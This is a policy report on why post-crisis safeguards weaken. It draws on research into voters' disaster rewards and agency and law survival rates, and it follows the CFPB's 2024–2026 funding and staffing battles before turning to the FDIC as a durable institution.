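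Suppose a safeguard costs 1 a year and saves 20 whenever there is a crisis. Its expected saving each year is 20 times the crisis rate, so it is worth keeping while the rate is above 0.05. The estimated rate falls to 0.05 when 20 + *t* equals 40, which is after 20 quiet years, so a careful observer would drop the safeguard then.

That reasoning works for a safeguard that only makes crises less harmful, such as a mask stockpile, because the observer would still see the crises. It fails when the safeguard prevents crises. The observer needs to know how often they would happen without the safeguard, but all the quiet years happened with it in place.

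If the safeguard stops nine crises out of ten, twenty quiet years with it provide only as much evidence about the underlying danger as two quiet years without it. The estimate then becomes 2/(20 + 0.1*t*). The table assumes the safeguard still saves an average of 20 for each crisis that would have happened without it.

| Quiet years | Estimated rate if the safeguard prevents no crises | Expected saving a year | Estimated rate if it prevents nine in ten | Expected saving a year |
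|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.0 | 0.100 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 1.3 | 0.095 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 1.0 | 0.091 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.033 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 1.7 |

In the second case, the observer should keep the safeguard for 200 quiet years. If the safeguard prevented every crisis, the quiet years would contain no information about the danger, and the estimate would stay at 0.1 forever.

This doesn't show that any particular safeguard works. A useless office can also go 20 years without a crisis, and its defenders can claim the credit. To tell a useful safeguard from a useless one, an observer needs other evidence, such as near misses, realistic exercises or the experience of countries without the safeguard.

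Learning from quiet years also looks too slow to explain the American cases. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank after eight years, when the simple estimate would have been about 0.07. The White House closed its pandemic directorate about two years after the Ebola epidemic ended, when the estimate would have been about 0.09. These numbers are only illustrative, and someone with a weaker initial belief would change their mind sooner. But both decisions probably had more to do with what officials wanted than with careful learning.

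### What voters reward

Elections could correct this if voters rewarded politicians who prepared for disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters do, using data on federal disaster spending and presidential votes in 3,141 US counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election they counted spending over the previous three years, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control.

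Rich or flood-prone counties may vote differently for many reasons besides spending, so Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county's vote changed as its spending changed. They also accounted for national swings in each election, disaster damage and the governing party's previous share of the vote.

They found that relief won votes. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, that was roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term.

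Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 over the longer term. The margin of error for the first figure runs from under $2 to about $13. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Indifference to prevention is only one possible explanation for these results. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief for whole communities, such as money to clear debris, did no better than preparedness, so voters may notice a check more than a public project. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that citizens can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation, the same problem as in the quiet-years example.

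Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that 69% of the 2,932 American adults they surveyed in 2021 wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. They also described to respondents governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. Most Trump voters, and most people with little trust in government, wanted pandemic prevention to come before pandemic relief.

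The researchers repeated part of the survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was getting much less attention. Support for spending more on prevention had fallen by only 6.6 points on a 100-point scale.

The survey sample was not random, and people may give a sensible answer in a survey and then vote for other reasons. But Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures have put to voters in general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period.

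The two studies can both be right, because the survey told people what the governor had spent. In a real election, voters see relief on the news after a flood and may never hear about a new drainage channel. Politicians also seem to misjudge public opinion, as state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Short says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more, but this is good advice only if they can get voters to notice the investment.

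Most people may want the government to prepare for pandemics, but they can't punish a president for emptying an office like OPPR, which they have never heard of.

### Why some reforms gain defenders

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines reforms in six areas, including taxes, farm subsidies and airlines. It argues that lasting reforms change the politics around a policy by breaking up the old arrangement of agencies, lawmakers and interest groups. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to close the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected them from competition. Airlines then rebuilt their businesses around the new system, and some that couldn't adapt merged or failed. The survivors would have found it costly to go back.

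The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but did not change how Congress passed tax bills. Lobbyists went back to the same lawmakers, and the tax breaks returned.

A reform can also survive because people depend on it. Workers began paying Social Security taxes in 1937, but the original law would not have paid monthly pensions until 1942. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous. Retired people later became some of the program's strongest defenders.

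People are less likely to defend safeguards against crises, because the main benefit is that something bad does not happen. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the benefits of Dodd-Frank were too widely spread and too distant for voters to rely on. Congress had passed the law largely along party lines and had not weakened the banks' political power. In 2013, Patashnik and Zelizer wondered whether people would still see a need for the rules if the stock market was booming ten years later. Congress loosened the rules in 2018, during a long rise in the market.

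Patashnik and Zelizer also noticed that banks had already spent huge amounts on complying with the law. Full repeal would have created new uncertainty, so the industry seemed to want the law weakened instead, and that is close to what it has got so far.

### Which explanation fits which case

Coffee's theory fits the bank rules best. Banks asked for the higher threshold, fought the 2023 capital proposal and sued over the stress tests, and no group of similar strength opposed them. But lobbying doesn't fully explain why so many Democrats voted for the 2018 law, because banks had been lobbying since 2010. Dagher's theory helps explain their votes, since by 2018 the economy was strong and the danger seemed remote. The cost of complying may explain why so much of the regime remains.

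A lack of supporters is the most useful explanation for the decline of the pandemic offices. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a similar weakness in the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave jobs to unemployed young people from 1933. Congress treated it as temporary and never gave it a solid institutional home, so it had no political base when the Second World War removed the need for it. OPPR was also weakly established, with borrowed staff and no secure budget.

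The timing fits this explanation too. Each time an office closed or emptied, a president or (in 2018) a national security adviser had recently taken over. None of these officials had to overcome an organized group that wanted to keep the office.

Fading memory is a much less convincing explanation for 2025. Most Americans remembered COVID-19 very well, and the administration had strong views about how its predecessor had handled it. OPPR also had a small budget and little money to give out, so hospitals, drug companies and states had no payments from it to defend.

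## How often do agencies and laws survive?

Well over half of the federal agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, though other agencies usually took over their work. Agencies were most at risk when the party that had created them lost both the White House and Congress. Congress repeals major laws less often than agencies end, but it often amends them. These counts leave out offices that still exist but have lost their staff, so they understate how often safeguards stop working.

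### Why two studies disagree

For a long time, the standard view was that agencies almost never end. In *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal organizations of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 organizations in 1923, only 27, or 15%, had disappeared by 1973. The 1973 group also included 246 newer organizations.

A later count produced a very different result. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997. He reports this as 62%, but 251 is 59% of 426.

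The largest problem is probably that Kaufman's sample favored agencies that survived. The 246 newer organizations included only those that lasted until 1973, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 was not counted. Many of the agencies on his 1923 list had already been running for decades and had outlived their weaker contemporaries. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, which is a better way to judge how long a new office is likely to last.

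Kaufman and Lewis also studied different sets of agencies. Kaufman covered organizations inside executive departments such as Treasury and Agriculture. Lewis included independent agencies, which may be easier to close, but he left out advisory commissions and any office too small for the government's official directory. Small units on the National Security Council staff, such as the pandemic directorate, would probably not have qualified.

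Finally, Lewis counted some reorganizations as endings. If an agency moved, took a new name and changed its functions, he treated the old one as finished, even if many of its staff carried on. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines along with most of its functions. The National Biological Service also ended around then, but most of its people and work went to the US Geological Survey. Lewis's approach would count both as endings. His figure is therefore a good measure of how often agencies end, but it overstates how often the government stops doing something.

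### From a yearly risk to a 20-year chance

Researchers usually describe survival with a hazard rate. For agencies, this is the chance that one still operating at the start of a year will end during that year.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis reanalyzed Lewis's data after removing temporary agencies and making some corrections. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 had ended. The 398 agencies lasted a total of about 6,300 "agency-years", where an agency that lasted ten years counts as ten. Dividing 227 by 6,300 gives an average hazard rate of 3.6% a year.

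Suppose the government opens 100 offices and each faces that 3.6% risk of closing every year. About 3.6 close in the first year, leaving 96.4. In the second year the 3.6% applies only to those 96.4, so slightly fewer close. After 20 years about 48 are left (100 × 0.964²⁰), so a new office would have a roughly even chance of lasting that long.

Kaufman's figures imply that only about 0.33% of agencies end each year, which would give an office a 94% chance of lasting 20 years. Small differences in the annual rate lead to very large differences in survival over two decades.

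### What predicts survival

Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the hazard rate while holding the others constant. Carpenter and Lewis ran a similar model. The table converts their published estimates into changes in an agency's yearly risk of ending.

| Feature | Lewis | Carpenter and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | About half the risk of agencies created by executive action | About 65% lower than for agencies created by executive order |
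| President from a different party than when the agency began | 67% higher | 62% higher |
| One party holds the White House and Congress | About double | 65% higher |
| Republican president | 46% higher | 95% higher |
| War | About 2.6 times as high | About 2.6 times as high |
| Meant to be temporary | About 3.7 times as high | Not included |
| Has its own line in the budget | No clear effect | No clear effect |

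The two columns rest on largely the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A statute makes a considerable difference over time. If agencies created by executive action faced a 4.8% risk of being closed each year and statutory ones 2.4%, about 37% of the first group would last 20 years, compared with 62% of the second. Lewis explains this partly by the fact that Congress must pass another law to close a statutory agency. Such agencies also win supporters on congressional committees more easily. But Congress may write laws for the agencies it cares about most, in which case some of the benefit comes from that support rather than from the statute itself.

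An agency is most at risk of being ended when one party controlled the whole government at its creation and the other party does now. Lewis estimates that this raises the yearly risk by 236% and makes the agency about 20% less likely to last ten years. He seems to have reached the 236% by adding effects that his model multiplies, so the true figure may be higher. Democrats held the White House and Congress when the CFPB and OPPR were created, and Republicans held both in 2025, but neither agency has been abolished in law.

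Agencies were also less likely to be closed when the government was short of money. In the later study, a budget deficit $100 billion larger (in 1995 dollars) was associated with about a one-third lower risk of closure. This is a little surprising, because politicians often say they are closing an agency to save money. Carpenter and Lewis argue that closing an agency rarely saves much at first, because the government must pay severance and move the work elsewhere. The association weakened when the researchers accounted for how many new agencies the government was creating.

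There is less evidence on whether an agency's place in the hierarchy affects its survival. Neither study directly tested whether agencies inside departments outlast independent ones. Carpenter and Lewis report that, in Lewis's other work, some agencies protected from political control lasted longer than agencies without that protection. In their own data, agencies created by a department head's order faced about a third less risk of termination than those created by a president's executive order.

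### How the risk changes with age

Anthony Downs, the economist behind the issue-attention cycle, wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to end. On this view, an agency is most at risk when it is new and has not yet built up supporters. Carpenter and Lewis instead expected the risk to start low, rise for a few years and then fall.

They reason that politicians don't know at first whether a new agency is any good. Politicians learn mainly from rare, visible failures, such as a scandal or a disaster. Closing an agency is expensive and very hard to reverse, so it makes sense to wait until failures have passed some threshold. Few agencies reach that threshold in their first year. The worst ones reach it over the next several years, and most of those that remain are competent enough never to reach it. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which oversaw savings and loan associations,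 is one agency that ended after a failure. Congress abolished it in 1989 after the industry collapsed and divided its duties among other agencies.

The data broadly support the predicted rise and later fall in risk. The raw hazard rate peaked about five years after an agency's creation, and in models that account for other influences, the peak came between five and 12 years. The evidence is weaker for the early rise than for the later fall. In the most flexible model, which estimates each year separately, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first and fifth years about 10% of the time.

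Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether agencies closed soon after visible failures, so the shape of the curve does not prove that politicians were learning. Their explanation also fits the pandemic offices badly. It implies that an office should be fairly safe after a few quiet years, because it has had few chances to fail in public, but the 2018 closing came after a few quiet years.

### Programs and laws

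An agency can survive while Congress ends the programs it runs. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that restructuring and termination of federal programs were both common. The study examined 2,059 programs that began between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programs were more likely to change or end when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, and terminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. This supports Lewis's finding about party control with separate data.

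Formally repealing a law is harder. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes how the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead collected major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and analyzed them with the same family of survival methods. They also compared five types of bill over 60 years and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa suggests in *Undoing Past Policies* that a new law can offer something to many different members in return for their votes, while a repeal mostly offers a return to the old rules. By the time a repeal is proposed, some groups will also have come to depend on the law.

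A law is most likely to be repealed in its first ten years, and the chance drops sharply after that. Repeal is also more likely when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. Single-party control of government made only a modest difference for laws, but it roughly doubled the risk for agencies in Lewis's study. This may be partly because presidents can close or reorganize some agencies themselves, while only Congress can repeal a law.

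A law that has lasted ten years can still be repealed. Congress repealed the banking barriers of 1933 after 66 years. Ragusa found little evidence that repeals are attempts to fix defective laws. If that holds for crisis laws, a repeal is weak evidence that the law was not working.

Congress amends laws much more often than it repeals them. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examines which significant laws Congress later amended. Laws passed by strong, unified coalitions went longer without amendment than those passed by diverse ones. Divided government at the time of passage also affected a law's chances of being amended.

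This finding seems to conflict with Patashnik and Zelizer's view that the largely party-line vote for Dodd-Frank was a weakness. But Maltzman and Shipan counted any amendment, including those that strengthened a law, so a bipartisan law might be amended more often and still keep most of its force.

Counting only repeals can make laws look more secure than they are. In July 2025, for example, Congress ended many of the clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 but did not repeal the act itself.

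### Agencies that exist only in law

All these agency studies count only legal endings. Carpenter and Lewis knew that a government could leave an agency "effectively dead" by cutting its budget. They set such cases aside partly because they considered them rare and partly because a deep budget cut often comes shortly before a legal ending. That judgment was reasonable in 2004 but is a poor guide to 2025 and 2026.

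In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, tried to shut several small agencies without a vote in Congress, and courts blocked much of the effort. President Trump then asked Congress to eliminate 46 agencies and programs in the budget for fiscal year 2026. Congress kept 44 of them, according to a count in Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE’s Final Failure*, including the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates industrial accidents. The two that lost their funding were the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and an office for relocating Navajo and Hopi families, which had almost finished its work.

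Federal agencies survived this period remarkably well if only legal endings count, but an agency can lose most of its contracts and staff without legally ending. The statute that establishes the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was still in force in early 2026, so a study using Lewis's method might well count the agency as surviving. By then the administration had canceled 83% of USAID's contracts and dismissed or put on leave nearly all of its 4,700 employees.

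Staff numbers give a better idea of what changed than a count of surviving agencies does. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* reports that the federal workforce fell from about 2.31 million in September 2024 to 2.08 million in January 2026, a drop of 9.9%. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) finds that staff numbers at 22 of the largest agencies fell by more than 11% from December 2024 to January 2026. Almost 378,000 people left these agencies during 2025, and the agencies hired about 127,000. Both the Department of Homeland Security, which lost about 1% of its staff, and the Department of Education, which lost more than 45%, would count as surviving agencies.

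These figures can't be used to estimate how likely an office is, in a given year, to lose the staff it needs to do its work. A department that loses a tenth of its staff may still do its job, while the loss of an office's only pandemic specialist barely changes the total. Nobody appears to have followed a large group of agencies from their creation and recorded when each one lost the ability to do its work. The 2025 count is also incomplete, because USAID did not provide the data GAO requested.

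## Does funding outside the annual budget protect an agency?

Funding an agency outside the annual budget can keep it open, but doesn't make it do its job. The CFPB is the best test, because Congress gave its funding unusually strong protection and opponents have attacked that protection in court, in Congress and from the director's office. In December 2026 the bureau still had an income and roughly 1,000 staff, but it was doing far less than before, mainly because its leaders since February 2025 wanted it to shrink or close.

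### How the bureau gets its money

In 2010 Congress exempted the CFPB from the yearly funding vote that most agencies depend on. The director decides how much is "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work and requests it from the Federal Reserve, normally once a quarter. The Fed must pay that amount from its "combined earnings", up to an annual cap, even if Congress passes no new funding law.

The Fed earns interest on bonds and loans and normally passes its profit to the Treasury. That profit goes into the same fund that pays for most appropriations, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* points out. The bureau therefore spends public money, even though Congress doesn't vote on its budget each year.

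The senators who drafted the law had in mind the failure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies that the government had to take over in 2008. Their regulator had depended on annual appropriations, which the Senate Banking Committee concluded had exposed it to repeated pressure from Congress. An industry that can't get a law repealed may still persuade a few members of a budget committee to cut funding for the agency that enforces it.

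The original cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses of about $4.98 billion, or $598 million for fiscal year 2013. The cap then rose with an index of employment costs and reached $823 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025). In July 2025 Congress replaced the 12% with 6.5% but kept the index. This lowered that year's cap to about $446 million ($823 million × 6.5/12), which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as a 46% cut.

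| Fiscal year | Cap at 12% | Cap at 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $598 million | Not yet law |
| 2025 | $823 million | $446 million |
| 2026 | About $862 million, if Congress had kept it | $466.8 million |

The last figure comes from the CFPB's 2026 layoff plan. Mondaq's *CFPB tells President, Congress it will need $279.6 million* reports that the bureau's acting director put the old cap at only $785 million in a letter, but that is probably the 2024 cap.

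### The Supreme Court and a new majority

The first serious attack was a constitutional challenge by trade groups for payday lenders. They argued that the bureau's permanent funding was not an appropriation made by law, which the Constitution requires before the government can spend money. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of its most conservative members, wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a stated source for stated purposes. The earliest Congresses had let the customs and postal services be funded by the fees they collected. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority was letting an agency finance its own agenda without congressional control.

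The decision left Congress free to change the amount. Republicans won the White House and both chambers that November and lowered the cap in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law. They used a budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with 51 votes instead of the 60 most bills need. The act passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the procedure did not allow it.

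Abolishing the bureau would also have needed 60 votes. Its funding law let it keep receiving money if Congress did nothing, but a narrow majority could still cut the most it could receive almost in half.

### A new meaning for "earnings"

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting director in February 2025. He requested nothing for the third quarter of that fiscal year, compared with $104.2 million in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Kaplinsky's *Vought requests $75.8 million for CFPB for 3rd quarter of fiscal year*. The bureau operated on unspent money. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director in President Trump's first term, had also requested nothing for one quarter in 2018 and used the bureau's reserves.

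Vought became more open about his aim in October 2025, when he said on a podcast that he wanted to close the bureau and would probably succeed within two or three months, Banking Dive reported. On November 7 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave him a new argument by concluding that "earnings" in the funding law means profits. Credit Slips' *CFPB Funding Sophistry from the Office of Legal Counsel* (2025) objects that Vought asked for the opinion himself, and that the bureau's existing legal position gave him no need to.

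The Fed had no profits because it bought many bonds when interest rates were low and since 2022 has had to pay banks higher rates on the money they keep with it (Sweet, 2025, *No, the White House can't defund the CFPB, judge says*). Suppose the Fed takes in $150 billion in a year and pays out $200 billion. It would have $150 billion from which to pay the bureau less than half a billion if "earnings" means revenue, but nothing if it means profit.

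The Justice Department (2025) advised that the director should report the shortage to Congress and the president. Vought did so, and told Congress that the bureau would need $279.6 million to continue its legally required work until September 2026. Congress had no obligation to provide the money. On November 20, Vought decided not to request money from the Fed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. Orrick's *CFPB files notice stating it can no longer draw from Fed ‘earnings’* (2025) reported that the bureau expected to run out of money early in 2026.

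Three federal judges ruled against Vought. The first was Amy Berman Jackson in Washington, who was already hearing a case the bureau's staff union had brought over layoffs. On December 30, days before the money was likely to run out, she called the new reading a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau and get around her earlier order against mass firings. Vought requested $145 million on January 9 but said he disagreed with her, according to the National Law Review's *In a Retreat, CFPB Submits $145 Million Funding Request Following Court Order* (2026).

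In March 2026, Judge Edward Davila in California issued a permanent injunction in a lawsuit by community groups. Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out his reasoning. Davila found that the director has a duty to work out what the bureau needs and to request it. He saw no authority for another agency's head to tell the Fed how to calculate its earnings. He noted that Congress writes "net earnings" when it means what is left after expenses, and it had not done so here. He added that reading "earnings" as profits would make the bureau's income depend on the Fed's balance sheet, although Congress had designed the funding to be steady.

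Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon ruled on September 25, 2026, for more than 20 states that rely on the bureau's data and complaint system. She held that "combined earnings" means the Fed's gross revenue, before expenses, and that Vought had violated the separation of powers by obstructing a funding system that Congress had created. By then, the court orders had forced him to resume requesting funds, and Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* describes his refusal as "now-suspended".

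### The argument that the judges are wrong

Some lawyers who specialize in consumer finance think the profits reading is correct. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, argues that Jackson misread the statute and ignored settled accounting principles. It takes no position on whether the bureau should close. In ordinary business use, a company's earnings are its profits, so a firm with a $50 billion loss would not have high earnings.

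The blog also raises a constitutional objection. When the Fed makes a profit, each dollar it gives the bureau is one that the Treasury would otherwise have received. When the Fed makes a loss, the transfer adds to the loss instead. On this view, Congress gave the bureau a share of a surplus, and courts can't turn that into a right to money when no surplus exists. The blog gives no weight to the fact that earlier directors all took the other view, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

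The point about ordinary usage is fair, but Davila's comparison with "net earnings" is better evidence because it draws on how Congress writes laws about money. Under *Loper Bright*, Vought's interpretation gets no more weight than his predecessors', so that ruling doesn't help him much. The Justice Department relied partly on the director's duty to report a shortage, but that duty makes sense under both readings because the cap could also leave the bureau short.

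Under the profits reading, the bureau would also lose its income when interest rates rise quickly and get it back when they fall, regardless of how well it was working or what voters wanted. Davila thought it would probably lose its money during economic upheaval, when consumers most needed the bureau. Former Fed officials also disputed the reading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Officials Face More Pushback on CFPB Funding Argument* (2025). But all three judges sit on trial courts, so a higher court could still disagree.

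### The fight over staff

The judges ordered the director to request money but let him decide how much was reasonably necessary. Vought requested $75.8 million for the spring quarter and $51.7 million for the summer. In the July letter, the CFPB (2026) told the Fed that it could carry out its legal duties with a much smaller budget and was requesting this sum only to comply with Jackson's order. The three requests of 2026 totaled $272.5 million, which was 58% of the year's cap and close to the $279.6 million Vought had told Congress he needed.

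Jackson issued the order in March 2025, after the administration had told staff to stop work. In April, after an appeals court partly suspended the order, the administration tried to dismiss about 90% of the staff. An appeals panel sided with the administration that August, but the full court agreed to rehear the case. In late March 2026, the Justice Department submitted a plan with smaller cuts, which would eliminate 1,152 full-time positions, or 67% of the workforce.

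On June 19, 2026, the appeals court refused to let the cuts begin. It returned the case to Jackson, as the administration wanted, but rejected a request to give her 45 days to reconsider her order, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). Press accounts correctly describe the plan as a cut of either two-thirds or about half, because they use different baselines. The 67% figure is measured against about 1,720 positions, but so many people had already left that the plan would remove a little under half of those who remained.

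The bureau and the union then agreed to suspend the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, and a judge approved the agreement, according to Berry (2026), *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*. Vought's term ended on August 1, and the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, took over. President Trump has nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. A Senate committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11 in September. Johnson will consider whether to go ahead with the layoffs, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). In early December the full Senate had still not voted, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was urging senators to confirm him in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026).

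The court orders stopped mass firings, but employees still left, and all those who had gone by July 2026 had retired or resigned. Those still on the payroll were largely idle in 2025, according to NOTUS's *DOJ Says CFPB Must Get Its Funding From Congress*. The bureau closed its regional offices, reduced benefits and announced that everyone would have to work at its Washington headquarters, though it has put that requirement on hold until a new director arrives.

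The bureau justified the layoffs partly by the lower cap. Its 2025 budget of $806.4 million included $526.4 million for pay alone, more than the $466.8 million cap, so Congress had made some cuts necessary. But staff numbers had already fallen by almost 40%. If all other costs fell in proportion, the old budget would shrink to about $490 million, and another 5% cut would bring it under the cap. Cutting two-thirds of the staff would reduce it to about $270 million, again close to the amount Vought had wanted. This estimate is rough, because rent and computer costs don't fall in proportion to headcount, but it suggests that the size of the planned layoffs depended more on the director's preferences than on the cap.

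Because of its new priorities, the bureau also does less work with the states. GAO found that the bureau stopped taking part in examinations that several states run together and withdrew from joint enforcement. The bureau plans to give low priority to lenders in states with "ample authority" to supervise them, but it has not named those lenders or defined the phrase. It has opened only one enforcement case under the new priorities.

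Basic administration may be suffering too. In October 2026 the bureau's inspector general reported foundational weaknesses in its computer security (Bracken, 2026, *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*). The bureau's chief information officer replied that the report lacked context and left out significant improvements.

### The objection from democratic control

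Critics of the bureau's funding have a serious argument that doesn't depend on what "earnings" means. Elected lawmakers normally control an agency by deciding every year whether to fund it. They can ask its head what the agency did with its last budget, and they can refuse to pay for a program that voters dislike. A CFPB director never has to persuade Congress to fund the bureau, because the director sets the request and Congress doesn't vote on it.

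Permanent funding also lets one Congress restrict later ones. If 55 senators want to defund an agency that needs an annual appropriation, they can vote down its money. If the agency's funding is permanent, they have to pass a new law, which 41 opponents can usually block and a president can veto. Democrats passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, largely without Republican votes, when they controlled Congress and the White House. Voters have since given Republicans control of both chambers three times and of the White House twice, and it is reasonable to ask why the 2010 decision should count for more than those later choices.

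The White House's economists calculate that the bureau received $8.9 billion from the Fed between 2011 and 2024, adjusted for inflation, which would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. They also estimate that its paperwork cost businesses $21 billion over the same period, according to Mondaq's *Trump administration says CFPB has cost consumers hundreds of billions of dollars*. Democrats answer that the bureau returned $21 billion to consumers. None of these figures shows whether the bureau did more good than harm. Part of Congress's job is to weigh such claims, but the funding law allows it to avoid doing so.

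Some Republicans go further and describe the bureau under Rohit Chopra, its director under Biden, as a rogue agency. The inspector general found in November 2026 that the actions under review had followed the bureau's procedures, according to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026), a partisan source. That weakens the charge of misconduct but doesn't answer the objection about control, because an agency can follow its own procedures and still do things that most voters oppose.

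However, Congress gave up less control than the objection implies. It set the cap by law and can change it, as it did in 2025. The Senate confirms each permanent director, and since a 2020 Supreme Court decision the president can dismiss the director at will. Congress also lets other bank regulators, including the FDIC, fund themselves through fees or premiums, and it pays for Social Security without an annual vote.

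The objection is also a poor defense of what Vought did. In July 2025 Congress considered the bureau's funding and settled on 6.5%. Four months later Vought, an acting director whom the Senate had not confirmed for that post, tried to make it zero. Anyone who thinks elected lawmakers should control public money should object to him overriding the figure they chose.

The objection is more convincing as an objection to the director's freedom to choose the amount. That freedom troubled Republicans when Chopra used it to expand the bureau's work. It has since helped Vought, who never had to ask a budget committee for the next year's money and explain why the bureau was opening so few cases. With an annual appropriation, lawmakers who wanted more enforcement would at least have had something to bargain with.

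### What the insulation was worth

Funding outside the annual budget helped the bureau most clearly at the end of 2025, when judges could restore its income because a permanent law already provided it. If the bureau had been waiting for an appropriation, no judge could have ordered Congress to pass one.

An annual budget might not have starved the bureau in that period. Congress kept almost all of the agencies that Trump asked it to eliminate for fiscal year 2026, partly because ordinary spending bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which requires some Democratic support. Republicans could lower the cap on the bureau's funding without any Democratic votes. Funding outside the annual budget may therefore have left the bureau's money more exposed in 2025 than an ordinary appropriation would have.

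Funding outside the annual budget probably mattered more in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's early years. Republicans controlled the House from 2011 to 2018, and many of them wanted to put the bureau under annual appropriations. If they had succeeded, the House alone could have withheld the bureau's money while it was still hiring its first examiners.

Funding outside the annual budget should also make it easier to rebuild an agency. After Mulvaney requested no money in 2018, the bureau went back to regular requests and later expanded its enforcement, without Congress having to vote to restore its income. A new director who wanted to do the same could request the full amount under the cap within months. At the 2026 level, that would pay for about 58% of the bureau's 2025 budget. Raising the cap back to 12% would take a new law, which Trump could veto until January 2029 even if Democrats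 gained control of both chambers. Hiring and training examiners to replace the people who left would take longer than getting the money.

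## Which post-crisis institutions lasted, and why?

The FDIC and the NTSB have both lasted for more than half a century. Both have work to do nearly all the time, and the industries they deal with mostly want to keep them. Similar bodies without these advantages have struggled or closed. The FDIC collects its own income from banks, but the NTSB has to ask Congress for money every year, so protected funding can't be the whole explanation. There are few cases to compare, though, and the NTSB looks less secure than it did two years ago because its members have lost their legal protection against dismissal.

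### Deposit insurance

Before federal deposit insurance, customers could lose their savings if their bank failed, so even a rumor was a good reason to withdraw. Banks then had to sell assets cheaply to raise cash, and sound banks failed along with bad ones. About 4,000 American banks suspended business in 1933. Congress created the FDIC that June, and its insurance began in January 1934. Only nine insured banks failed that year.

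Any depositor can understand the FDIC's promise to repay each customer of a failed bank up to a limit, however bad the bank's loans turn out to be. The FDIC usually closes the bank on a Friday and sells the accounts to another bank, so customers can use their money again by Monday. No one has lost an insured deposit since the scheme began. Congress has raised the limit from $2,500 to $250,000 in several steps and has never lowered it.

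Banks pay for deposit insurance through premiums that go into a fund. The law sets the fund's minimum size at 1.35% of insured deposits, which covers ordinary failures but not a general crisis. After a bad run of failures, the FDIC charges the surviving banks more, and it can borrow from the Treasury in the meantime.

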